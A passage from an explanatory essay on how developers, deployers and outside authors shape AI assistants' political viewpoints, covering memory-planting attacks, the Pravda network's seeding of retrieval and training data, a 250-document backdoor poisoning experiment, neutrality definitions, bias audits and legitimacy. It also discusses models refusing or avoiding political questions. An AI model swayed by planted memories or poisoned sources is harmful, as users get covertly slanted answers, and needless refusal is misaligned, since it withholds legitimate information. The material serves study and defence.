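A planted memory can also affect conversations that have nothing to do with the original page. Microsoft imagines someone who asks for the day's top stories and gets one outlet's selection and framing, because the assistant's memory includes a note that the outlet is the most reliable. The landlord might ask about rent caps months after clicking a lobby's button. The answer and its citations would look ordinary to her. She could find the note in her memory settings, but she might not think to look there.

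### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to reach models through sheer volume is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites were apparently not meant for human readers; according to The Decoder, one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. At a conference in Moscow, the American-born propagandist John Mark Dougan told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

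Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Their audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of responses, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in the rest.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, objects that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Its researchers ran their own test of four chatbots in April 2025, using 13 prompts. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

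Almost all of those 34 citations came in response to very specific questions about stories that no mainstream outlet had covered, such as detailed ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. The reply therefore attributes the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. On this account, the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find nothing else. If grooming had worked, they should have cited it on broad topics too.

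The data-void explanation fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. Only 4 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. The false claims in the other 17 must have come from somewhere else, possibly other websites, the training data or plain error, and the study was not designed to find out which. Its 13 prompts are also too few to show much about how often any of this happens.

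The two explanations are also compatible. An author who invents a story about a laboratory creates a topic that no reliable outlet has covered, and then supplies the only articles about it. The reply concedes that people can create data voids artificially, and Lawfare describes both accidental exposure and deliberate seeding. However, the evidence weighs against the idea that millions of articles have shifted models' general outlook on Russia.

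Volume can still mislead a reader who takes copies for independent reports. Suppose one honest report of an event doubles the odds that it happened. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but ten copies of one report would only double them. A network of nearly 200 sites exists to make copies look like independent reports. Publishing on this scale is now cheap. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined another campaign and found leaked AI-writing instructions in articles on 50 of its 84 sites, including one to "Talk About Putin Positively".

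Later audits tested newer models and produced very different rates. Greene and Shapiro, in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier work for using few questions and not making clear how they were chosen. They built a system that generates questions automatically, and summarise the results in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, studied the Latvian parliamentary election for a NATO research centre. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes how the British think tank Demos studied claims from one EU-sanctioned outlet. GDI deliberately chose topics with no mainstream coverage.

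| What the researchers asked about | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine, five models | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives, and fewer on ordinary questions |
| The Latvian election, four assistants | 18,263 | Cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |
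| Claims from one sanctioned outlet, five models | About 3,000 | About one in six supported the claims; 52% refuted them |
| Contested topics in data voids, two models | 128 each | About 70% repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites |

These rates don't form a trend, because citing a site is different from endorsing its claims. But they broadly fit the idea of data voids, since the highest rate comes from topics that nobody else had covered and the lowest from ordinary news. The language of the question also mattered in the Latvian results, so a Russian speaker and a Latvian speaker in the same city could ask the same thing and get answers based on quite different sources. Exposure did not rise before the vote, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants retrieve sources.

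A single case can easily mislead about whether outside content shaped an assistant's answers. In March 2026, fake videos showed two rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan, and 11 of 24 answers were a confident yes. They present this as a sign of the fakes' influence. But Claude's main example was a different musician, Serj Tankian, and they could find no such criticism from him. The fakes may have contributed, or the answer may have been a guess that a famous Armenian-American singer would have said something.

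Most of these studies concern false claims, which are not viewpoints in themselves but can affect an assistant's viewpoint by leading it to treat a settled matter as open. In the Harvard study, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claim presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". An outside author may therefore get an assistant to present a claim as disputed even when it won't present the claim as true.

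### Text in the training data

Outside authors also write most of a model's pretraining data. The best evidence that this affects a model's stance comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight and colleagues. They found text from China's state-coordinated media in training datasets. When they trained an open model further on such text, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English.

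The further training shows that this kind of text can shift a model's stance. The comparison between languages is weaker evidence, because Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides state control. Together, they still make a good case that state-controlled text influences models, even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. State editors wrote for Chinese readers for decades, and developers could later collect that text.

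In a 2025 experiment, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more data did not need more poisoned documents. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. People often cite the experiment as proof that an outsider could give a model a viewpoint with very little text, but the researchers did not test that.

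Viewpoints are probably harder to move. Nobody else on the web uses the trigger phrase, so the model learns about it only from the 250 documents. Rent caps appear in far more documents than that, many of which contradict the lobby, and 250 more would have to compete with them. An obscure subject, such as a small party or a local dispute, is closer to the trigger case. It might appear in so few documents that one determined author could supply most of them, though the experiment doesn't show this either.

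Developers can remove sources before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers excluded Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, which they believe nobody had done before. The choice is defensible, but it is also a decision about viewpoint because it affects how the model will describe the war in Ukraine.

### What the defences leave open

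Developers can train models to separate data from instructions, which deals with hidden commands. This training can't help with a planted article, which influences the model through its content rather than through commands. OpenAI also asks deployers to mark untrusted text as untrusted, and warns that without the marking a model may find it extremely difficult to tell a stranger's instruction from the deployer's.

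Ranking or excluding sources goes further. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites attributed to hostile states, which search tools could skip. That would remove known offenders, and Greene and Shapiro report that Gemini already cites no Kremlin-linked domains. The list would miss new sites, however, and trust in a good site may extend to its comment section, as Microsoft points out. Somebody also has to decide which sites to list, which is fairly easy for sanctioned state outlets but much harder for a lobby group or a partisan newspaper.

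Citations let readers check an answer, but they show only which pages an assistant named. Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that a text can change a verdict without leaving a recognisable trace. Citing a bad source without a warning can also make it look respectable. In the Harvard study, 30 answers cited Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, and only one of those answers explicitly warned that the site spread disinformation.

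Checking facts does nothing against documents that are true. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to balance the evidence instead. A small classifier labelled each retrieved document, and the software passed on two that supported the proposition, two that opposed it and one neutral document. They also tried telling the model that its sources might be one-sided. These are the scores with seven added documents per topic:

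| Defence | All added documents support | All added documents oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Warning only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The warning alone had little effect, presumably because a model can't take account of arguments it hasn't been given. Most of the effect came from balancing. But the software can only balance what the search has found, and in a data void there may be nothing on the other side. The classifier also mislabeled about one in ten of the added documents, mostly by confusing support with opposition. And a fixed quota gives each side two places whether or not the evidence is evenly split, so it is better suited to topics like rent caps than to topics like vaccines.

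A quota also does not stop the lobby from speaking for its whole side. If the lobby's pages rank highest among those opposing caps, they take both of that side's places, and a small landlord with a more moderate objection gets none.

### What authors can ask for

Outside authors have no right to give an assistant orders, but they may have other claims on it. OpenAI recognises one kind in a root-level rule that requires the model to respect creators and their intellectual property, for example by not printing song lyrics or getting round a newspaper's paywall. This protects authors against copying, which is a different harm from an assistant distorting what they wrote.

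An economist might find that a rent cap reduced the supply of flats but left most existing tenants better off. If an assistant reports only the reduced supply under her name, she has a real complaint, much as she would against a newspaper that did the same. Her complaint would stand even if no reader was harmed and the assistant's overall verdict on caps was correct. She could reasonably ask developers for a way to report such errors and get them corrected.

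An author's claim to be included is harder to support. An assistant that reads five pages leaves out thousands, and no author has a right to be among the five. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) takes the position in its title. There is a good case for that position, but it mainly benefits readers who would otherwise see one side. Political parties are a partial exception. A party is the authority on what it proposes, though not on whether its proposals would work, so an assistant that describes its housing policy only from its opponents' pages treats it unfairly.

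Authors who disguise themselves have a weaker claim to fair treatment, at least for the disguised text. A lobby can't easily complain that an assistant ignored its fake newspaper, but it can if the assistant also ignores its signed reports. Excluding those would punish open advocacy too and give the lobby less reason to be open.

Respecting authors' rights can also make the evidence worse. A newspaper is entitled to put its reporting behind a paywall, but an assistant that respects the paywall then has to answer from free sources, which include most articles by propagandists and lobbies. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill gaps in coverage in advance, and also calls for more support for journalism. That support would at least give journalists a reason to let assistants read their reporting.

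## Whether a neutral default is possible

Developers, deployers, users and outside authors can slant an assistant's answers towards their own views, which is why many people would prefer a default that favours nobody. OpenAI's objectivity rule and Anthropic's aim of even-handedness are attempts at one. But "neutral" has several meanings, and an answer that is neutral in one sense can be slanted in another.

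### Five standards for one question

Suppose a user asks whether her country should raise taxes on the wealthy. Suppose also that 70% of the public want higher taxes and 30% don't, while economists who study taxation split 45% to 55%. (These figures are invented.) She could mean at least five things by a neutral answer:

- Equal space: each of n positions gets 1/n of the answer, so here the two sides get half each.
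- Space in proportion to public opinion: the case for higher taxes gets 70% and the case against gets 30%.
- Space in proportion to expert support: the case for gets 45% and the case against gets 55%.
- No verdict: the answer can divide its space in any way, but it must not state or imply which side is right.
- Equal approval: supporters and opponents of the tax approve of the answer equally, and as much as possible.

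The first three standards can't all be met at once, because they would give the case for the tax 50%, 70% and 45% of the same answer. Equal space also depends on how many positions there are. If some people want to tax large inheritances more but leave incomes alone, there are three positions, and two of them favour taxing the wealthy more. An answer can meet the no-verdict standard with any of these divisions, or even with nineteen sentences on one side and one on the other.

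*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a paper from 2026, gives the equal-approval standard an exact form. Let a₁(y) be the approval of answer y among the tax's supporters and a₂(y) its approval among opponents. First discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. From the rest, choose the answer with the smallest gap |a₁(y) − a₂(y)|. With more invented figures, the choice might look like this:

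| Answer | Space for and against | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50/50 | 55% | 75% |
| Public opinion | 70/30 | 80% | 40% |
| Expert support | 45/55 | 48% | 80% |
| Something in between | 60/40 | 67% | 66% |
| Refusal | None | 30% | 30% |

The refusal has no gap, but the first step removes it because other answers please both sides more. The rule then selects the 60/40 answer, which counting positions, voters or economists would not have produced.

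*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* defends this rule by arguing that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, and that people who didn't know which side they would be on would choose such a rule. But approval is easy to distort. If supporters of the tax became harder to please, and their approval of every answer fell by ten points, the rule would move the answer towards them. The rule could also let through a falsehood that both sides believe. The paper allows that one might sometimes prefer approval in proportion to each side's size, which reopens the choice between counting sides and counting people.

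A single written definition doesn't end the disagreement either. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) defines a neutral text partly as one that presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". Four models rated texts from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. All four gave the same rating to only 34% of the Wikipedia texts and 14% of the Grokipedia texts, though their ratings were usually within a point of each other. On the tax question, "fairly" could mean half the space and "proportionally" could mean 70%.

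### The impossibility argument

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant can be fully neutral. With some steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. Every answer selects. Even a long answer about taxes leaves out most of what people have written about them, and something has to come first.
2. Selecting requires a standard, whether or not anyone has written it down.
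3. Every standard is contested. Equal space helps the less popular position, and people who disagree about taxes may well disagree about whether that is fair.
4. So no answer is neutral by everybody's standard.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that the obvious ways to make an assistant neutral fail. Aiming for the middle doesn't work because moderate views are a political position too. Having the assistant say nothing doesn't work either, because they think silence favours the stronger side, although a user who gets no answer about taxes can ask somebody else. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. And because a model's output is partly random, a model that was neutral on average would still give some slanted answers.

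The third premise is the crucial one. People who want different outcomes often accept the same procedure, as two football teams accept a referee. If most supporters and opponents of the tax agreed that equal space was fair, it would still be a useful standard even if a few people objected. Fisher and colleagues discuss a similar view, that some forms of neutrality are possible for people who accept the values behind them. The argument therefore shows that no answer can satisfy every conceivable standard, but not that no standard could win wide acceptance.

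Fisher and colleagues don't want developers to give up on neutrality. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so an answer can come closer to it without reaching it. In the tax example, an answer that gives 95% of its space to the case for higher taxes is further from neutral than a 70% answer by every standard that divides up space. Approximation can therefore rule out badly slanted answers without anyone having to choose between those standards. Between 45% and 70%, though, any move towards the public's split is a move away from the economists', so approximation can't identify the best of the reasonable answers.

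They propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality, each with a cost:

| Technique | What it would mean for the tax question | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives the current tax rates instead | Readers may take this as support for those rates |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable position | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
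| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the slant | The slant can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | It can't fit advice to the person |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own politics | It may reinforce what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
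| Neutrality through diversity | Several assistants lean different ways | Users may not know which way each one leans |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites, so calling both neutral stretches the word. Reflective neutrality is hard to tell from sycophancy unless the user has asked the assistant to mirror her. Diversity is more promising in principle, since readers have long coped with newspapers that take sides, but it requires assistants with different viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models leaned the same way.

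### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means training models to serve people with different values, instead of training them towards a single set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, perhaps combined into one reply. Reasonable answers are those inside the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable in public. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a perspective on request, so it can discuss taxes as a social democrat would and then as a libertarian would. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If 70% of that population want higher taxes, the model should favour them in about 70 of every 100 separate conversations on the subject.

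Distributional pluralism would make an odd default for advice, because the model would be balanced only across many conversations and each user sees just one. Seventy users would read that taxes should go up, and thirty that they shouldn't. The approach makes more sense when a researcher wants a model to imitate a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two benchmarks that test for it against opinion surveys.

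Steerability can't supply a default, because it only describes what happens once somebody has asked for a perspective. That leaves Overton pluralism, which is close to what most people probably mean by a balanced answer. An earlier system produced such answers by having several models, each trained for a different community, contribute to a summary. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single model, which can be small, to cover the range of views.

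However, the definition specifies which views belong in the answer but not how much space each gets, so the choice between 50% and 70% remains. Somebody also has to decide which views fall inside the window. An answer about taxing the wealthy could include the view that all taxation is theft, or the view that nobody should be allowed a billion dollars. Many people consider one of these reasonable and the other absurd.

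### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their models

Late in 2025, both companies published tests of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covers one subject from opposite political sides, such as a request about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

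In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The scores aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of the even-handedness ratings in a sample, which eases the worry about having Claude grade Claude. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair shows bias depends on whether neutrality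 requires doing what the user asks or only replying in a neutral tone.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 98.3% on the test without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came mainly from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish good models from one another.

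OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, which run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant with charged language
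- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models, the worst of which were GPT-4o at 0.107 and o3 at 0.138. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The scale has no natural pass mark, since even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero.

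OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, emails and computer code, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would equal 10% of the political ones. The test also leaves out web search, which matters a lot for questions about current politics.

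### What readers and journalists found

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and his colleagues Hall and Grimmer let readers decide what counts as slanted. They had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of unlabelled answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Readers saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford GSB reports that they perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

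Because the parties agree, this is stronger evidence than a complaint from one of them. Perceived slant is an imperfect measure, though, because an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who is wrong about the facts. That is less likely to explain these results, since the questions were mostly about trade-offs between values. Readers, particularly Republicans, also saw less slant when the models were given a short instruction to be neutral, so the models could evidently have written more balanced answers than they did by default.

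The Washington Post ran a simpler test of six models in June 2026. It put political questions to them and sorted the answers by whether they argued only the left-leaning side, only the right-leaning side, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
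| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its AI assistant Arya as built on conservative principles, but Arya leaned left far more often than right. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The percentages appear to be based on 30 questions. If so, each answer accounts for about three percentage points, and Claude and Grok differ by a single answer.

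Findings outside the United States are more mixed. The study of writing tasks before the Swedish election found that models usually took positions in the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, differing most on migration, crime and gender (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). In Denmark, researchers found that popular models tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, and placed the models in the centre or to the left of it (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Before the Spanish general election, chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference (Catalan News, *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election*, 2026).

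These findings can all be true because parties in different countries disagree about different things. The same answer on healthcare could be moderate in Stockholm and left-wing in Texas. A developer that sells the same model in both places has to choose one political center for both, or adjust the model to each and accept that its definition of neutrality will vary by place.

### Passing one test and failing another

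Four companies appear in both Anthropic's test and the Washington Post's, although with different versions of their models:

| Company | Even-handedness on paired requests | Left-only answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 95% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |

In the table, Anthropic's score on paired requests is for Claude Opus 4.1. The companies rank in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But a reader who saw only the middle column would think all four models were close to balanced, while one who saw only the last column would think only one was.

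Newer versions may explain some of the gap, but the tests also measure different things. Anthropic's grader compares how fully a model engages with each of two paired requests, not which side the replies favour, even though some of the requests ask for the model's opinion. The Post's test looks only at which side the answers argue. A model that writes an excellent essay on taxes for whichever side the user requests would do well on Anthropic's test, even if it argues for higher taxes whenever somebody asks it directly. A model that answers every direct question with two balanced paragraphs, but writes a feeble essay whenever a conservative asks for help, could do well on the Post's test and badly on Anthropic's.

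The wording of the task also matters. In the Swedish study, GPT stood out for its neutral texts, but GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model in the Post's test. The Swedish researchers asked, in Swedish, for texts such as blog posts and analyses, which don't call for a verdict the way a direct question does. A model can also meet the no-verdict standard without being balanced. In the audit by the Center for Information Technology Policy, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, but its emphasis shifted slightly towards their own party when memory was on.

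Some researchers have stopped looking for a single score for neutrality. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses editorial standards written by senior experts for each type of request, because a balanced summary looks different from a balanced reply to a leading question. Graders follow a flowchart that ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality". *NewsBench* (2026) applies similar standards to American politics, using automatic judges trained against roughly 300 expert-labelled examples. Both papers concede that other definitions of neutrality might be as good.

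Headline figures can hide choices about what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI tested four chatbots in 2026 and found that 90% of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That 90% would include an answer with a poor source but no slant.

### When a question stops being contested

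Balance can mislead when one side has very little evidence. If an assistant gives a weak position the same treatment as a strong one, readers assume that the two are equally credible. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism", and it is also known as false balance.

Anthropic's test could even encourage false balance. The grader looks for similar strength of evidence in both replies, so on a topic where nearly all the evidence points one way, a model would score higher by padding the weaker case than by being accurate. A score of 100% would therefore be a strange target, even though Anthropic separately wants Claude to be factually accurate and many of the topics are probably more like taxes, where the evidence is less one-sided, than like vaccines.

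For factual questions, an assistant can avoid much of the problem by stating how much disagreement there is instead of giving each side space in proportion to its support. For example, if most studies find that a tax raised less money than its supporters expected, the assistant can say so and then explain why a minority disagree. But counting studies can't settle questions about values, such as how much inequality a society should tolerate.

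When the Post asked six models whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. This made its answer the most neutral of the six by the equal-space standard, but a standard that takes other countries' rights seriously would fault it for treating a war of conquest as an ordinary policy option. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. A standard based on American opinion would count their answers as biased, but someone who regards execution as a violation of human rights would not.

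The Decoder objects to the Post's test because some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. That is a fair defence of some answers, but not of GPT-5.5's answers on taxing the wealthy or government health insurance, which neither science nor human rights has settled.

Somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and each candidate has a weakness. Experts can estimate what a tax would raise, but they have no special authority on what is fair. Public opinion is a poor guide to minority rights, which exist partly to restrain majorities. A developer can write its own list of settled questions. OpenAI, for example, has its models call slavery and genocide wrong, but few cases are as clear.

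Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 questions based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer them directly, without balancing opposing views. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%, which made it too balanced by their standard. A declaration that many governments have endorsed is a better authority than one company's opinion, but its articles are very general. The declaration protects both the right to own property and the right to social security, so both sides of the tax dispute can quote it.

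When a developer wrongly decides that a question is settled, the harm depends on whether the assistant will still discuss the other side. If it will explain, when asked, what dissenters believe and why, a user who doubts the decision can look into it. If it refuses, the mistake becomes much harder to notice.

Developers could also publish the procedure for choosing responses. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree that anyone could inspect, which sorts questions by type and assigns each type a response. They admit that it would be rigid and that people could interpret its branches differently, even for a question like whether human activity causes climate change. As an alternative, they describe letting users vote on responses, which would adapt more easily but tends to favour the majority.

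Until better tools exist, technology executives are "effectively left to decide" which way models lean, as one of Westwood's co-authors writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. If developers published a list of the questions they consider settled, executives would still make that decision, but users could see it. At present, a user who gets only one side of an argument usually can't tell whether the developer considers the matter closed or hasn't noticed that its model leans.

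## Arguments about who has the right to decide

An assistant without instructions still has to handle a question about rent caps in some way, and a few companies currently decide how. Whether they have the right to do so is a question of legitimacy.

### What makes a decision legitimate

Sociologists and philosophers use the word "legitimacy" differently. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) follows the sociologists, for whom power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. Philosophers more often ask whether that belief is correct. People could be mistaken, for example, if they trusted a company because of its good publicity or failed to trust a careful public body.

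The sociological sense matters in practice because good performance doesn't guarantee acceptance. Abiri gives the example of social media, which let far more people publish, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should control who gets heard.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, divides the philosophical question about power into what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. A tenants' charity that tells its assistant to favour rent caps may have a good purpose, but one can still ask whether it follows rules that visitors could know about and challenge, and whether anyone gave it the right to influence them. Lazar thinks a good purpose is not enough, because a benevolent ruler might change his mind and his subjects could not stop him. In *Lecture I* (2024), he gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews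 the company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it has its position only because Facebook decided to create it.

People who claim a right to decide usually appeal to one or more of five sources:

| Source | The claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The people affected agreed | Whether they knew what they were agreeing to and could refuse |
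| Accountability | Others can make the decider explain, pay or stop | Whether anyone can detect a bad decision |
| Expertise | The decider knows more | Whether the question is one that knowledge can settle |
| Ownership | The product belongs to the decider | How far ownership covers effects on other people |
| Fair procedure | The process gave everyone's claims a fair hearing | Who designed the process |

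A sceptic might say that an assistant's viewpoint is too weak a form of power to need justification. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that coercion is the more pressing concern when people worry about AI companies imposing values. Suppose an assistant refuses on moral grounds to order meat. Its makers coerce the user only if she can't easily buy meat some other way; otherwise, she is no worse off than a customer in a vegan shop.

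That test works well for refusals but badly for slanted answers. A slanted answer about rent caps doesn't stop a landlord from doing anything, so by this test nobody has coerced her. But Lazar's definition of power includes shaping what people believe, and the landlord can't avoid an influence she hasn't noticed.

### Developers: someone has to choose

The developer's case goes roughly like this:

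1. A model will treat rent caps in some way by default, so somebody has to choose the default or leave it to chance.
2. The developer is best placed to choose, because it trains the model.
3. The developer answers for the result.
4. Whoever has to make a choice and answers for it is entitled to make it.

One objection is that the developer could hand over the choice, for example by asking each new user how the assistant should treat political questions. But somebody still has to write the options and decide what the assistant does when users skip the question. OpenAI hands over much of the choice by having its models follow instructions from deployers and users. It argues that training them to obey only instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for restraint, but the company still decides whose instructions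 count and what the model does when it has none.

Being able to train a model is also different from being entitled to choose what it learns. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on a written constitution all fail to give morally controversial answers political legitimacy, according to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are training methods, which can carry out decisions from any source. They separate the normative problem of what the rules should be from the technical problem of getting a model to follow them. For example, an outside assembly could write the principles, and a developer could train on them much as it trains on its own.

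The developer can reply that the two problems are hard to separate. "Be balanced" settles very few cases, and someone has to turn it into thousands of judgements about particular answers. The model does some of this work when it ranks answers against the written principles, as *Lecture I* describes. An assembly that wrote only the principles would therefore leave much of the decision to the developer and its model.

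Accountability is a stronger argument for some decisions than for others. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, the victim can complain, sue or go to a newspaper. If it leans slightly towards rent caps, there is no identifiable victim, and researchers can detect the lean only by comparing many answers. Developers can say that researchers and journalists now make such comparisons regularly. This puts some pressure on developers, but it is much weaker than the power to remove the people who made the decision.

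The most serious objection is that a few firms choose an assistant's viewpoint for very many people who did not appoint them. Newspaper owners also choose a viewpoint for their readers, and hardly anyone thinks readers should elect the editor, but those readers can see a newspaper's politics and buy another one. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that society could prevent coercion by making sure people always have several differently aligned AI systems to choose from. In one comparison of 24 models, however, American readers from both parties thought nearly all of them leaned the same way, so someone who switches assistants to escape that lean may find it in the next one too.

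The argument therefore supports a caretaker's right to decide, because somebody has to set a default today and nobody else is ready to. But a caretaker should publish its reasons, accept correction and give way if a body with a better claim appears.

### The critics of company constitutions

Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" invites comparison with national constitutions. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, points out that a country's constitution typically gets its authority from the consent of the governed or a founding democratic act. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution alone. Frazier asks what authority the company had to choose the principles and who the AI is accountable to if people contest them. No outside court can enforce the text, and Anthropic can change it at any time. But he credits the document with making Claude's intended values more explicit.

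Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, also welcome the openness but criticize the 2026 text for never mentioning human rights. Anthropic's earlier constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They argue that human rights law would have given the document an internationally legitimate foundation and a common language across countries.

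This criticism is more convincing about where the rules should come from than about how they would change an assistant's viewpoint. Both sides could quote the declaration, as in the tax dispute, so Claude couldn't use it to decide how to answer a tenant or a landlord. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, describes this as a trade-off. Rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods such as housing give more guidance but have less support.

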